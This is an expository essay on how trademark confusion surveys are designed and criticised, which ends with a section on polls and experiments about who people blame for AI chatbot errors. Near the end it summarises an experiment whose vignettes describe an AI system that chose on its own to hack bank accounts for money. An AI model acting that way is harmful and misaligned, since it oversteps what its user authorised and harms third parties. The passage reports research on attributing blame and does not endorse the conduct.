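The Eighth Circuit upheld the ban on the name Quirst but said it might well have decided differently if it had been hearing the case afresh. Seven-Up had its own evidence from Phoenix, where researchers asked shoppers to recall, without looking, which soft drink they had just bought. Of the 70 who said Squirt, three (4%) had actually bought Quirst. This result is compatible with the 23% in SquirtCo's survey, because a shopper can know which drink she picked up and still believe that one company makes both.

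Researchers have since changed the format considerably. They usually show respondents the older brand, take it away, and then show a group of products that includes the newer brand and several unrelated ones. In a dispute between barbecue sauces, for example, respondents looked at a shelf of ten products that included Raging Bull sauce. They then saw Bull's-Eye sauce and four other products one at a time, and said whether each was the same brand, or from the same company, as something they had seen earlier. The extra products make it less obvious which two brands the survey is about, but badly chosen ones can make it more obvious. In a case about food processors, the judge compared the defendant's machine to a bearded man in a police line-up of clean-shaven ones, because it stood out from the other four machines.

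A Squirt survey suits lesser-known brands that buyers are likely to see close together, such as rival products on one shelf or one page of search results. Respondents don't need to remember the older brand because the researcher has just shown it to them. Critics usually object that the survey creates a comparison nobody would make in real life. In a dispute between Gap, which used the name Workforce for jeans, and a company that used it for socks sold at Sears, 35% of respondents in a Squirt survey said that both products came from the same company. Gap's expert, Hans Zeisel, estimated the likelihood of confusion at below 1%, based on how many people knew the two brands and how likely they were to come across both.

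The survey format can decide the result. When the publisher of *The Book of Virtues* sued over *The Children's Book of Virtues*, its Squirt survey found 36% confusion and the defendant's Eveready-type survey found 6.6%. The court gave both little weight. It thought the Eveready-type survey could have missed a lot of confusion because few people would recall the older book unprompted, and it couldn't tell how respondents had understood the Squirt survey's closed question.

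### Questions about approval

Approval is harder to ask about than manufacture because most people have never wondered who approved a product. In a case about the video game Donkey Kong, interviewers asked whether the game was made "with the approval or under the authority" of the producers of the King Kong films. An appeals court called this an obvious leading question. Another court objected to asking whether two brands were connected "in any way", because that wording prompts people to look for a connection, however remote.

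The wording can also turn a question of fact into a question of law. In a case about insulin pens, interviewers asked whether the pens' maker "had to" give permission for another company to name the pens on its packaging. The judge rejected the question because it asked what respondents thought the law required, not whether they thought the maker had given permission. Two years earlier, another judge in the same New York court had accepted a "had to" question in a dispute over the champagne brand Dom Pérignon. Swann agrees with the earlier judge, arguing that ordinary people know how common licensing is, but he concedes that most courts don't take that judge's view.

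Better wording may not solve the problem, because people can infer approval from what they believe about the law. Jack Daniel's, the whiskey company, sued the maker of a dog toy that parodied its bottle. One survey respondent said that the toy company must have had to get permission to copy the product. Justice Sotomayor warned in 2023 that such answers may reflect a mistaken belief that every parody needs permission. This respondent probably did believe that Jack Daniel's had approved the toy, but seems to have inferred this from a general assumption about the law. A count of people who believed the toy was approved would include this respondent, but a judge would still have to decide whether the toy company should be held responsible for that assumption.

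### Whom to ask, and what to do about guessing

A survey's universe is the population whose beliefs matter, and a survey of the wrong universe can be worthless whatever its size. The owner of Domino sugar surveyed women who did their household's food shopping and asked what else the company behind Domino's pizza made. Seventy-one per cent said sugar. An appeals court rejected the survey because the women were likely buyers of sugar rather than of pizza, the product whose name was in dispute. In the Eveready case, the general public was a suitable universe because almost everyone buys bulbs, lamps or batteries.

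The researcher also needs a fair way to select people from the universe. In a dispute over shoes, the plaintiff's lawyers sent an employee, who knew which answer her employer wanted, into a New York park wearing a pair of the defendant's shoes. She interviewed 46 passers-by who looked rich enough to afford the plaintiff's shoes and asked if they could identify the pair she had on.

Respondents should see a product much as a buyer would, and say what they think about it now. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which guides American judges on technical evidence, warns that people are unlikely to accurately predict their reactions to a hypothetical situation far from anything they know. An earlier edition gives judges a checklist for the questionnaire, including whether the questions were clear and unbiased, whether filter questions reduced guessing, why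 the researcher chose open or closed questions, and whether question order affected the answers.

A filter question finds out whether someone has an opinion before asking what it is. An interviewer might ask, "Do you have any belief about whether another company approved this product?" and ask the next question only of people who say yes. A screening question keeps people outside the universe from taking part, as when the Eveready interviewers turned away lamp-industry workers. Researchers also tell respondents not to guess, and they list "don't know" among the answers. They should still count people who choose it in the denominator when they calculate the percentage, because a court wants to know about all likely buyers, including those with no opinion. Dropping these people from the Phoenix survey would have raised the rate from 23% to 41%.

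Open questions, such as "Who makes this?", let people answer in their own words and are less likely to suggest an answer. But they test recall, which is harder than recognition, so they can miss beliefs that a person would readily confirm from a list. Closed questions detect more of these beliefs but also record more guesses.

Researchers also have to sort open-ended answers into categories. Before reading any answers, they should decide how to count a person who names the right product but the wrong company, names two companies, or just reads out the label. Ideally, the people sorting the answers wouldn't know which version of the product each respondent saw.

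Most trademark surveys include a question such as "What makes you think so?", and judges like to quote the replies. The trademark lawyer Charles Henn, also writing in The Trademark Reporter, argues that these replies can't show what caused a belief because people often can't tell what influenced them and offer a plausible reason instead. He would find the cause by changing the product and seeing whether the survey answers change. He would still accept the "why" replies as a way to weed out respondents who type gibberish, or as a sign that someone had the older brand in mind. Some judges disagree with him, and one discounted two rival surveys because neither had asked why.

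### The control stimulus and the net rate

Some people name a famous brand no matter what they are shown. To find out how many, the researcher shows a second group a control stimulus, which is a version of the material without the feature under test. The researcher then subtracts this group's rate of naming the brand from the first group's to get the net rate.

Hans Zeisel used a control in a case about cooking sprays. He showed shoppers photographs of six grocery items, including a spray called Pan-Lite, and asked which brands they had seen. Of those who recalled a brand for the spray, 45% said PAM, the market leader, which wasn't in any of the photographs. Other shoppers saw the same set with a different rival, Mazola or Wesson-Lite, in place of Pan-Lite, and 7% of them said PAM. Subtracting that 7% from the 45% gives a net rate of 38 points. Neither the Eveready surveys nor the Squirt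 surveys had a control, so all their percentages are gross rates, which include any guessing.

Suppose Corvane is a leading coffee brand sold in a brown paper bag, as many coffees are. A new company starts selling Corvella coffee, also in a brown paper bag. A researcher recruits 600 coffee buyers and randomly divides them into two groups of 300. The test group sees the Corvella bag. The control group sees the same bag with the name Delmora on it. Everyone answers the question "Who makes or puts out this coffee?"

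In the test group, 114 people (38%) name Corvane's owner. In the control group, 63 people (21%) do, even though nothing on their bag resembles the name Corvane. The net rate, 38 − 21 = 17 percentage points, is the estimated effect of using "Corvella" instead of "Delmora". It equals 51 people in a group of 300, but the researcher can't tell which of the 114 they are.

Another 600 buyers would give slightly different figures. The standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies from sample to sample, is

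√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 300 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 7 points, on either side of 17, so it runs from roughly 10 to 24. If the researcher repeated the whole survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. It would look just as precise if the researcher had interviewed tea drinkers.

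It would also look just as precise with a poor control. The next table keeps the test group at 38% and changes only what the control group sees.

| What the control group sees | Control group naming Corvane's owner | Net rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delmora" in the same brown bag | 21% | 17 points | 10 to 24 |
| "Delmora" in a blue tin | 6% | 32 points | 26 to 38 |
| "Corvessa" in the same brown bag | 33% | 5 points | −3 to 13 |

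Using the blue tin as the control makes the confusion look almost twice as large. Some people thought of Corvane because of the brown bag, which any coffee company may use, and the researcher has wrongly attributed that effect to the name. Using "Corvessa" as the control hides most of the effect, because that name is so close to Corvane that it causes confusion of its own, which is then subtracted. The interval now includes zero, so the newcomer could argue that its name confuses nobody.

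Shari Diamond, whose work did most to make controls standard in trademark surveys, says a control should share as many of the test product's characteristics as possible, except the one being tested. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this. In a case between two snack bar makers, Kind claimed six features of its wrapper as its own, and its expert chose a control wrapper that had none of them. The court agreed with the other side that this couldn't show whether the whole combination caused the confusion or just one or two ordinary features, such as a clear front panel. When 24 Hour Fitness sued a gym called 24/7 Tribeca Fitness, the judge thought the control should have been another gym that advertised round-the-clock opening, since nobody can own that idea. In a case about Maker's Mark bourbon, known for the red wax that drips down the bottle's neck, the survey's control was a red wax seal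 without drips, which may itself have been confusing.

### What net rate is enough?

No court has set a minimum survey rate for proving confusion. The Seventh Circuit compared Union Carbide's 55% with rates between 11.4% and 25% that had helped to prove confusion in earlier cases, and the Eighth Circuit regarded about 25% as sufficient. These precedents date from before controls were standard, so they are a poor guide to net rates. A gross rate of 25% could be a net rate of 20 points or of two, depending on the rate in the control group.

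Later cases offer better comparisons. In the barbecue sauce case, the court held that a net rate of 26% supported a finding of likely confusion. When the estate agency Re/Max sued over a competitor's red, white and blue signs, 25.3% of respondents connected the competitor's sign with Re/Max, compared with 2.7% when the sign had no red and blue bars. The court accepted that difference of about 23 points as evidence of confusion. In the cooking spray case, an appeals court said the trial judge had dismissed Zeisel's 38-point result too quickly. Kind's survey had a net rate of 15%, but the objection to its control made that figure hard to use.

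Lawyers often cite 10% as the minimum net rate, a figure that Swann takes from J. Thomas McCarthy's treatise on trademark law. Swann has suggested accepting a net rate somewhat below 10% in an Eveready survey but requiring more than 10% in a Squirt survey, because it picks up more guessing. He admits he knows of no case or research to support either proposal. He also spent much of his career commissioning surveys for brand owners, who would benefit from a lower minimum.

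The coffee survey's 17 points would exceed the 10% mark, though the lower end of its interval only just reaches 10%. A judge would weigh the result alongside other factors, such as how similar the names are and how carefully people choose coffee. Where the case was heard could also matter a lot, since the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama has said it is moving away from survey evidence.

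## Do those surveys measure what consumers believe?

The coffee survey's net rate of 17 points doesn't distinguish buyers who were certain when they named Corvane's owner from those who picked a name to be helpful. It also doesn't measure whether any of them cared who made their coffee. Critics of trademark surveys have raised both problems, along with several about how experts word survey questions, and some have tested their criticisms in experiments.

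### Guesses that count as beliefs

A standard survey classifies people as confused or not confused, with a "don't know" option that few choose. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) repeated surveys from real disputes and added a question about how sure people were. Its respondents all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

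One of the disputes concerned WineBud, a proposed wine brand. Anheuser-Busch, which brews Budweiser and Bud Light, opposed the name's registration. Its expert told 400 people that the wine might soon go on sale, then asked which company put it out, whether that company was connected with any other, and whether any other company approved or sponsored the wine. 24% named Anheuser-Busch or one of its beers in at least one answer. The US trademark office's appeal board found this convincing and ruled that the name was likely to cause confusion.

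Beebe and colleagues asked similar questions of 1,034 people who had bought wine in the past year, and 183 of them (17.7%) named Anheuser-Busch or one of its beers. After each answer, the researchers asked respondents how likely it was to be correct.

| How likely the answer was to be correct | People | Share of the 183 | Share of all 1,034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea, just guessing | 81 | 44% | 7.8% |
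| Somewhat likely | 64 | 35% | 6.2% |
| Very likely | 36 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Definitely | 2 | 1% | 0.2% |

Only the 38 people in the last two rows, or 3.7% of the sample, had much confidence in their answer. A control group wouldn't have revealed how few were confident. It would have removed people who say "Budweiser" about any wine, but not someone who guesses Budweiser because "WineBud" contains "Bud". The name caused that person's answer, so it would still count toward the net rate. A control measures how many answers the name caused, but a survey needs another question to find out how many of those answers were beliefs.

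For the Squirt format, the researchers used two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, whose bottles both had a picture of lips. They showed 102 people the bottles side by side, and 25 (24.5%) said the same company put them out. Many courts would accept that rate as evidence of confusion. Nine of the 25 then admitted they were guessing or said a common maker was only "somewhat likely", which left 16 (15.7%).

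The drop from 24.5% to 15.7% depends on counting everyone who was unsure as not confused. But the published percentages imply that 33 of the 68 people who correctly said "different companies" were also guessing or only somewhat confident, a larger proportion than among the 25 who said "same company". If we exclude the unsure people from both groups, along with the nine who said "don't know", 16 of the remaining 51 (31%) said "same company", which is higher than the original rate. Both calculations are legitimate. The 15.7% estimates the share of all shoppers who hold a firm mistaken belief, while the 31% is the share of people with a firm belief who are mistaken.

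Beebe and colleagues want courts to count only people who answer "very likely" or "definitely". One of their reasons is that a civil court decides whether something is more likely than not, and only those two answers clearly express a belief that strong. This argument is weak because that standard applies to the court's finding that enough consumers are mistaken, and doesn't require each of those consumers to be that confident in her own belief. "Somewhat likely" may also mean 60% to one person and 20% to another.

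Their better reason is that market researchers commonly use the top one or two answers on a scale to predict what people will buy, and studies of actual purchases support the practice. A hesitant belief may also disappear once a shopper sees the real bottle. But a shopper who is only half sure that Budweiser makes a wine might still buy it, because a cheap bottle isn't worth the trouble of checking.

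Asking about certainty can also help a brand owner. Coca-Cola's opposition to the registration of Chero-Cola was the first trademark dispute in which an American court received survey evidence. Coca-Cola's psychologist, Richard Paynter, showed people 20 typed brand names, including Coca-Cola, and then 40 names, with Chero-Cola in place of Coca-Cola. He asked them to sort the 40 names into six piles according to whether they had seen each one before and how sure they were. In his first experiment, 28% thought they had already seen Chero-Cola, and 82% of those people were "absolutely certain". Paynter was testing memory, not beliefs about who made the drink, but his method shows that experts knew how to record certainty a century ago. Beebe and colleagues suspect that later experts stopped asking about certainty because brand owners, who paid for most surveys, had little to gain from the answers.

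Weak beliefs might also make survey results hard to repeat. Beebe and colleagues reran a survey on whether "Pretzel Crisps" is a brand or the common name for a kind of snack. The maker's expert had found that 55% of people thought it was a brand, but only 27% of 81 people in the new survey did. Both surveys also asked about six comparison terms, and Beebe and colleagues call the results for those terms virtually identical. They suspect opinions about Pretzel Crisps shifted because people held them weakly, though they say they can't prove it.

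The comparison terms only partly support this explanation. Respondents in both samples split almost evenly on "Flavor Twists", which suggests that it was hard to classify, yet the share who called it a brand barely changed (48% and 52%). The share who recognised "gourmet popcorn" as a common name rose from 72% to 86%. The two samples may have contained different kinds of people. Whatever the cause, a 28-point gap between two nearly identical surveys is worrying because a judge often has only one survey from each side.

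### Small changes in wording

Experts word the questions in Eveready surveys differently. *Fixing Ever-Ready* (DeRosia, 2019) reviewed 20 surveys by prominent experts, identified several wordings that federal courts had accepted, and compared them in four experiments. Seemingly trivial differences in wording consistently changed the rate of confusion, by enough to move a survey across the courts' usual threshold. This happened whether people could look at the product while answering or had to rely on memory.

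Subtracting a control group's answers removes only part of this effect. If a question makes everyone more willing to name a famous brand, the rates in both groups rise and the net rate stays about the same. But if the question encourages people to think of another company that might be involved, people looking at the Corvella bag in the coffee survey would quickly think of Corvane, while people looking at the Delmora bag would have no similar name to remind them. The rate would then rise mostly in the test group, which would raise the net rate.

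DeRosia proposes two standard versions of the questions. A brand owner who sues would have to use the version that tends to find less confusion, and the defendant would have to use the other, so each side's survey would be biased against the side that paid for it. Suppose the brand owner's survey finds 12% confusion over a name and the defendant's finds 22%, in a court that looks for about 15%. Neither side could win with its own survey, and the judge would have to decide on other evidence. If even the brand owner's survey found 30%, the brand owner would have a strong case.

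This would stop experts from choosing whichever wording suits their client, which matters because brand owners commission about two-thirds of the surveys in these disputes. It wouldn't reveal the true rate of confusion, since neither version is necessarily accurate. Independent researchers could give each version to a random half of their sample and report both results. The gap would show how much the finding depends on the wording.

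### Brands that people recognise but can't recall

The wording can inflate an Eveready result, but lawyers also complain that the format fails to detect confusion. Specialists once reserved the format for "top of mind" brands, which people name when they hear only the type of product. A New York judge still took this view in 2018. Isaacson and Botner describe a continuing argument about whether the format suits lesser-known brands.

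*An Empirical Assessment of the Eveready Survey's Ability to Detect Significant Confusion* (Poret, 2019) tested the top-of-mind requirement with three brands, including Kix. For each type of product, Poret asked 300 people to list every brand they could think of. He then told 200 other people about an invented product whose name matched or resembled that of a less-mentioned brand. He asked them what else the brand made, and whether any other company was affiliated with the product or had approved it.

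| Older brand | People who listed it unprompted | Invented product | People whose answers pointed to the older brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta soda | 6.3% | Fanta juice | 56.0% |
| Fila sneakers | 5.3% | Pheela sneakers | 30.5% |
| Kix cereal | 3.0% | Kixx snack bars | 25.0% |

Poret concluded that a similar name can bring a brand to mind far better than the type of product can. He didn't use a control group because he was answering the charge that Eveready rates are too low, and a control could only have lowered them further. But the lack of a control weakens two of his three results, because he counted anyone who said "soda" in the juice survey or "cereal" in the snack bar survey as thinking of the older brand. Many drinks companies sell both juice and soda, and many cereal companies sell snack bars, so some people might have given the same answers about a brand with an unrelated name,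 such as Delmora. The Pheela result is more convincing because he counted only people who mentioned Fila.

Even the Pheela result may include people who were only reminded of Fila. Jerre Swann points out in The Trademark Reporter that someone who hears "Pepsi" may think of Coke while knowing that different companies make them. Poret asked about shared makers and approval, but not how confident people were in their answers. After the WineBud experiment, it would be unwise to assume that most of them were confident.

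Fanta, Fila and Kix are also familiar brands that people happened not to list, so the tests don't show what happens with a brand that hardly anyone knows. Poret responds that a low rate may be correct for such a brand. He cites Valador, which sold simulation software named Vive, mainly to NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Valador sued the maker of a virtual-reality headset with the same name. An Eveready survey found no confusion, and Poret thinks this was accurate because people shopping for a headset would never come across the software. He accepts that the format can miss confusion if shoppers are likely to see the two brands close together.

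Researchers who ask an open question about a shop's chatbot face a similar difficulty. If hardly anyone names the model's developer, the other respondents may believe that no outside company built the model, or they may assume that one did without knowing its name. Asking "Do you think another company built the software?" would separate the two groups, but it might also suggest the idea to people who hadn't considered it.

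### Asking people why

Charles Henn bases his objection to the question "What makes you think so?" on research that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. They found that people's explanations of what had influenced them were much like the guesses of outside observers, and Henn reports that later studies have consistently found the same.

In the coffee survey, for example, the brown bag might lead a buyer to name Corvane's owner. People usually tell who makes a coffee by its name, so if asked why she gave that answer, she might say, sincerely but wrongly, that it was because the name sounded familiar.

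Henn suggests that experts in the 1970s may have asked "why" because they had no control groups and needed other evidence that the brand name had caused the confusion. Courts still use the replies this way. In a dispute between T-Mobile and another phone company, the judge noted that 31.6% of respondents had mentioned the colour of the store. If Henn is right, these replies show that people consider colour a good reason to connect two phone companies, but not that colour led them to do so. He finds it odd that judges admit such replies when they are supposed to admit only expert evidence based on reliable methods.

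The "why" question is worth keeping because the replies can clarify what people mean. A survey that recorded only "yes, Jack Daniel's approved the dog toy" would have missed the respondent's assumption that the toy company needed permission. The explanation doesn't prove that the assumption produced the answer, because the respondent may have thought of it afterwards, but it does suggest an experiment that could test this. A researcher could tell half the sample that the law doesn't always require permission for a parody, then compare how many people in each half think Jack Daniel's approved the toy.

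### Questions that produce their own answers

Some respondents who have no opinion choose an answer almost at random, which the survey researcher Jon Krosnick calls "mental coin-flipping". Others try to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

Some surveys contain evidence that respondents infer answers during the survey instead of reporting beliefs they already held. When the US Supreme Court considered in 2020 whether "Booking.com" could be a trademark, the evidence included a survey in which 74.8% of respondents called it a brand name. In the same survey, 33% also called "Washingmachine.com" a brand name, although no company used it. They presumably inferred this from the ".com". In a much older case, General Motors, which makes Cadillac cars, sued a company that sold Cadillac boats. One respondent had "no idea" who made the boats but answered "car" when the interviewer asked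 what else the company made.

In the vodka experiment, nine of the 102 people said they didn't know whether the same company put out both vodkas. When the researchers asked them to guess, six leaned towards "same company". Counting those six as confused would have raised the reported rate from 24.5% to 30%. Nine people are too few to show which way undecided people usually lean, but the example shows how pressing for an answer can add to the confusion that a survey reports.

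Giving people the option to say "don't know" doesn't solve the problem, since fewer than 10% of those 102 people used it. In the Phoenix survey about Squirt and Quirst, 43% said they didn't know, even though the interviewers hadn't offered that answer. Perhaps people paid for online tasks felt more obliged to give a proper answer than shoppers stopped outside a grocery store. The two surveys differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

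Some questions imply that a connection exists. In a 2007 case, a New York judge rejected a survey that asked whether a magazine's advertisements and those for a phone service came from the same company. The judge thought that asking the question created the impression of a relationship. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs* reports that being asked about something generally has little or no effect on people's later attitudes and beliefs. Knowledge questions are an exception, because people who have answered one tend to know more about the subject the next time. A trademark question is therefore unlikely to leave people with a lasting false belief, but it can still prompt a false answer that is counted in the survey's results.

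Some beliefs that people form during a survey are ones they would have formed anyway. A shopper who picks up an unfamiliar bottle may decide who made it, and a survey that shows her the same bottle can fairly record what she decides. The result is misleading if she would never have considered who made it without being asked. This is a particular risk with endorsement. A customer who reads a chatbot's answer about returns may follow it without wondering whether anyone at the shop has approved it. If a researcher then asks whether the shop approves of the answer, she will probably say yes, which is reasonable but doesn't describe anything she was thinking when she read it.

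### Beliefs that make no difference

Even a mistaken belief that consumers really and firmly hold may not affect what they do. In *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), the law professors Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argue that certain kinds of confusion should count as infringement only if they are material, meaning that they affect what consumers buy. Beebe and colleagues cite several scholars with similar views, including Glynn Lunney, who accepts that buyers usually care who made a product but thinks they are less likely to care about other connections. He points out that false advertising law already requires proof of materiality for claims that an advertisement only implies.

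A formula from consumer psychology, associated with Martin Fishbein, separates this objection from the one about uncertainty:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

A is a person's attitude to a product, and each numbered term represents one claim about the product, such as "Harley-Davidson approved this cruise". In each term, b is how likely she thinks the claim is to be true, from 0 to 1, and e is how good or bad she would consider it if it were true.

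Suppose one motorcycle rider is certain that Harley approved the Hogs on the High Seas cruise but doesn't care. For her, b is 1 and e is 0, so the belief adds nothing to the cruise's appeal. Another rider would value Harley's approval at 10 points but thinks there is only a 20% chance of it. For her, b is 0.2 and e is 10, so the belief adds 2 points. Swann's survey would have counted both riders as confused if both had named Harley. A researcher who screened them by confidence would keep the first rider and drop the second, although only the second rider's belief makes her more likely to book.

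Materiality therefore has to be measured separately. Asking riders whether Harley's approval would matter to them is unreliable, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. A researcher could instead tell a random half of the riders that Harley had approved the cruise and the other half that it hadn't, then compare how many in each group wanted to book. This would probably overstate the effect, since a plain statement attracts more attention than a vague impression from a name. The researcher also couldn't find the share of riders who are both confused and care about approval by multiplying the two separate shares. Devoted Harley fans might care most about approval and also know best which events are official, in which case few riders would be in both groups.

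In a discussion that Tushnet (2023) wrote up on her blog, Beebe asked what an infringement survey would look like if the main purpose of trademark law were to promote competition. Tushnet answered that it would have to consider materiality. Beebe and colleagues, however, would have courts require reasonably firm beliefs instead of making materiality a separate legal requirement, arguing that people are more likely to act on firm beliefs. This would be simpler to apply, but as the two riders show, firmness is a poor substitute for materiality if people differ in how much they care.

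Limiting materiality to purchases would also leave out some real effects. If the cruise goes badly, a rider who never cared about Harley's approval may still think less of Harley. AI answers are often free, so a mistaken belief about who endorsed one can't affect a purchase price, but it may affect whether the reader follows the advice, checks it or complains about it. The customer who bought the heater relied on the chatbot because she thought the facts came from a newspaper, so that belief was material. Her correct belief that a machine wrote the answer may have made no difference.

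### Beliefs about permission

Trademark law may itself create some of the mistaken beliefs about approval that it then protects, a problem scholars call circularity. Suppose people assume that nobody can print a university's symbols on a T-shirt without a licence. When they see such a shirt, they conclude that the university approved it. If it did not, a survey counts them as confused, and a court relies on the survey to ban unlicensed shirts. Shops then sell only licensed shirts, so the assumption becomes more accurate and more common, and the next university to sue will find it easier to show confusion.

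Beebe and colleagues describe a related process. If courts ban even slightly confusing names, shoppers have less reason to read labels closely and become easier to confuse, which seems to justify banning more names. Beebe and colleagues also suggest that protecting features such as the yellow of a sticky note or the red sole of a shoe teaches people to treat similar features as signs of who made a product. Both processes are plausible, but showing that they happen would require tracking people's beliefs before and after the law changed, which a survey for one lawsuit can't do.

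Swann, who accepts questions about permission, thinks an Alabama football fan who sees a crimson and white shirt with a red elephant on it will recognise the university's symbols at once, without a lawyer's help. This is a fair defence of the survey as a measurement, since the fan does believe the shirt is official. It doesn't address the charge of circularity, which concerns where the belief came from and whether the law should protect it.

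Beebe and colleagues also doubt that most people hold firm views about what the law requires. They expect answers about permission to be especially weak and easily swayed by what the researcher seems to want. The football fan may be an exception, because official merchandise is so common in college sports.

AI users have much less experience to draw on. Someone who sees a Getty Images watermark on a generated picture might believe that AI companies have to pay for the photographs they train on, and so conclude that Getty licensed its pictures. Someone who believes that anyone can train on web images for free would have no reason to assume a licence. These two people could understand equally well how the model works and still give opposite answers about whether Getty approved. A widely reported court ruling on AI training could therefore change the survey's results even if the watermark stayed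 the same. A researcher can at least detect this by asking people separately whether they think Getty gave permission and whether they think the law required it.

### What a better survey can repair

Most of the faults in how these surveys collect answers are easy to fix. Researchers can identify people who are guessing by asking a follow-up question, and can measure how much the wording matters by giving different wordings to random groups. Controls can address some of the remaining faults, as can the Squirt format for lesser-known brands. The answers still wouldn't be perfectly reliable, but the remaining errors would be easier to see.

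Even with better survey questions, a court must still decide whether to count a belief that is hesitant, that changes nobody's behaviour, or that people hold only because of earlier rulings. Some remedies may suit weak beliefs better than strong ones. Beebe and colleagues suggest that a disclaimer might correct a weak belief and be less burdensome than a ban on the name. *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion* (Beebe, Germano and Steckel, 2026) later reported related experiments. In the WineBud experiment, 17.7% of people connected the wine with Anheuser-Busch, and 3.7% did so with confidence. Reporting both figures, rather than only the 17.7%, leaves the court to decide which one matters.

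## Whom do people credit and blame for AI outputs?

In one large international poll, most people blamed a chatbot's mistakes on the company that used it. In a British survey about AI summaries of the news, more than a third of people agreed that the news outlet named beside an error should be held responsible for it. Researchers have also run experiments with invented stories, and some of the results seem to contradict each other. People may well judge these situations differently, but part of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions and named different parties.

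### Two polls about AI mistakes

The polling company YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 people in 17 markets about the chatbots businesses use to deal with customers. The poll probably dates from 2024. YouGov's article about it cites a recent example of an airline chatbot that wrongly promised a passenger a discount, and a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada in a similar case in February 2024.

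YouGov asked who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Of the respondents, 54% named the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and 3% the customers, while 3% said no one was to blame. The other 14% presumably didn't know or gave another answer. So people can tell a deployer from a developer when a question names both, but many of these respondents may not have thought about the difference until they saw the list. The Copilot users described earlier never mentioned it.

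It is less clear what people meant by their answers. YouGov's article uses blame, responsibility and "onus" interchangeably. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*, a trade report on the poll, says people were deciding who should make sure chatbots are accurate. The customer who bought the heater blamed the developer but could still think the shop should have checked its chatbot's answers, so her reply would depend on how she read the question.

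Another YouGov question, which asked whether companies are generally responsible for incorrect information from different sources, gives a better idea of what AI changes. Companies were held responsible by 79% of respondents for errors on their websites, 76% for errors by customer service staff, and 71% for errors by AI chatbots. The website and staff figures work much like the control group in a trademark survey. They suggest that the share of people who hold a company responsible is only about 5 points lower when a chatbot makes the mistake instead of an employee. The difference between chatbots and websites was 7 points in Great Britain (81% against 88%) and 10 in France (57% against 67%). However, the same people probably answered about all three sources and may have tried to be consistent.

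The 71% is also well above the 54% who said the company was most to blame. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% held the company responsible without naming it as most to blame. A poll that lets people name only one party would not record that these people hold the company responsible.

The British survey, conducted in 2025 by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, asked 2,000 UK adults about AI assistants that summarise the news. Press Gazette, a news site about journalism, reports that 36% said AI providers should ensure the accuracy and quality of the answers, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules. Another 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even if the AI introduced the error. Someone could consistently hold all three views, because they concern different tasks.

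Another result, closer to YouGov's question, is that 35% "instinctively" agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The word "instinctively" suggests a timed test, in which researchers also record how fast people respond and usually treat fast answers as gut reactions.

The share of people who hold the news provider responsible therefore ranges from 23% to 35% within one survey. The two statements mean much the same, so the format probably explains part of the gap. The second named only the news source, so people didn't have to weigh its responsibility against the AI provider's. People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially when they're in a hurry. A control statement, such as one that held the reader responsible, would have shown how many people agree with almost anything.

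Even the lower figure gives news outlets reason to worry. According to a report by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, 42% of UK adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. They are only predicting their own behaviour, but the result suggests that an outlet can lose trust among readers who don't think it was at fault.

The wording of the question matters a lot. In *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults that Ipsos ran for the BBC that spring, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, twice the 31% in the survey about AI assistants. Both figures could be right, because governing AI in films, radio and news is a broader task than keeping news summaries accurate.

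People may blame a company for its own chatbot far more than they blame a news outlet that an AI gets wrong, but comparing YouGov's 54% with the BBC survey's 23% can't show this. In terms of the earlier example, YouGov's question was about the shop, which chose to put the chatbot on its website, while the BBC survey's was about the newspaper, which had no such choice.

The other parties don't match either. "AI providers" can cover both the developer and the deployer, because the company that offers an AI assistant has often built the model as well. In YouGov's poll 80% of people named one of those two roles, whereas 36% in the BBC survey named AI providers. The gap doesn't show that people expect less of AI companies when the subject is news, because YouGov asked who was *most* to blame for a mistake, while the BBC survey asked who should ensure that answers are accurate. Another 31% in the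 BBC survey named the government or regulators, which don't appear among YouGov's reported answers. YouGov also polled people in 17 markets, while the BBC survey covered one.

### Who decided to do it?

Pollsters ask about mistakes in general, and each respondent imagines a different one. In an experiment, researchers can describe a single incident, change one detail and see whose share of the blame changes.

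In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself. They then rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

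| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user much less once the AI had chosen the method, but whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. On average, they still gave the user 49 points of blame for a crime she hadn't asked for. An average near 50 can come from people who all think the user is half to blame, or from people who strongly disagree with one another. In an earlier run of the middle version with 50 people, the user's average blame was 45 and the standard deviation was 35, so opinions varied widely.

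Another experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the orders and a human did the hacking. Participants gave the human 87 points of blame for hacking accounts, compared with 47 for an AI that had done the same on a human's orders. They seem to have thought that a machine is less able than a person to refuse an order.

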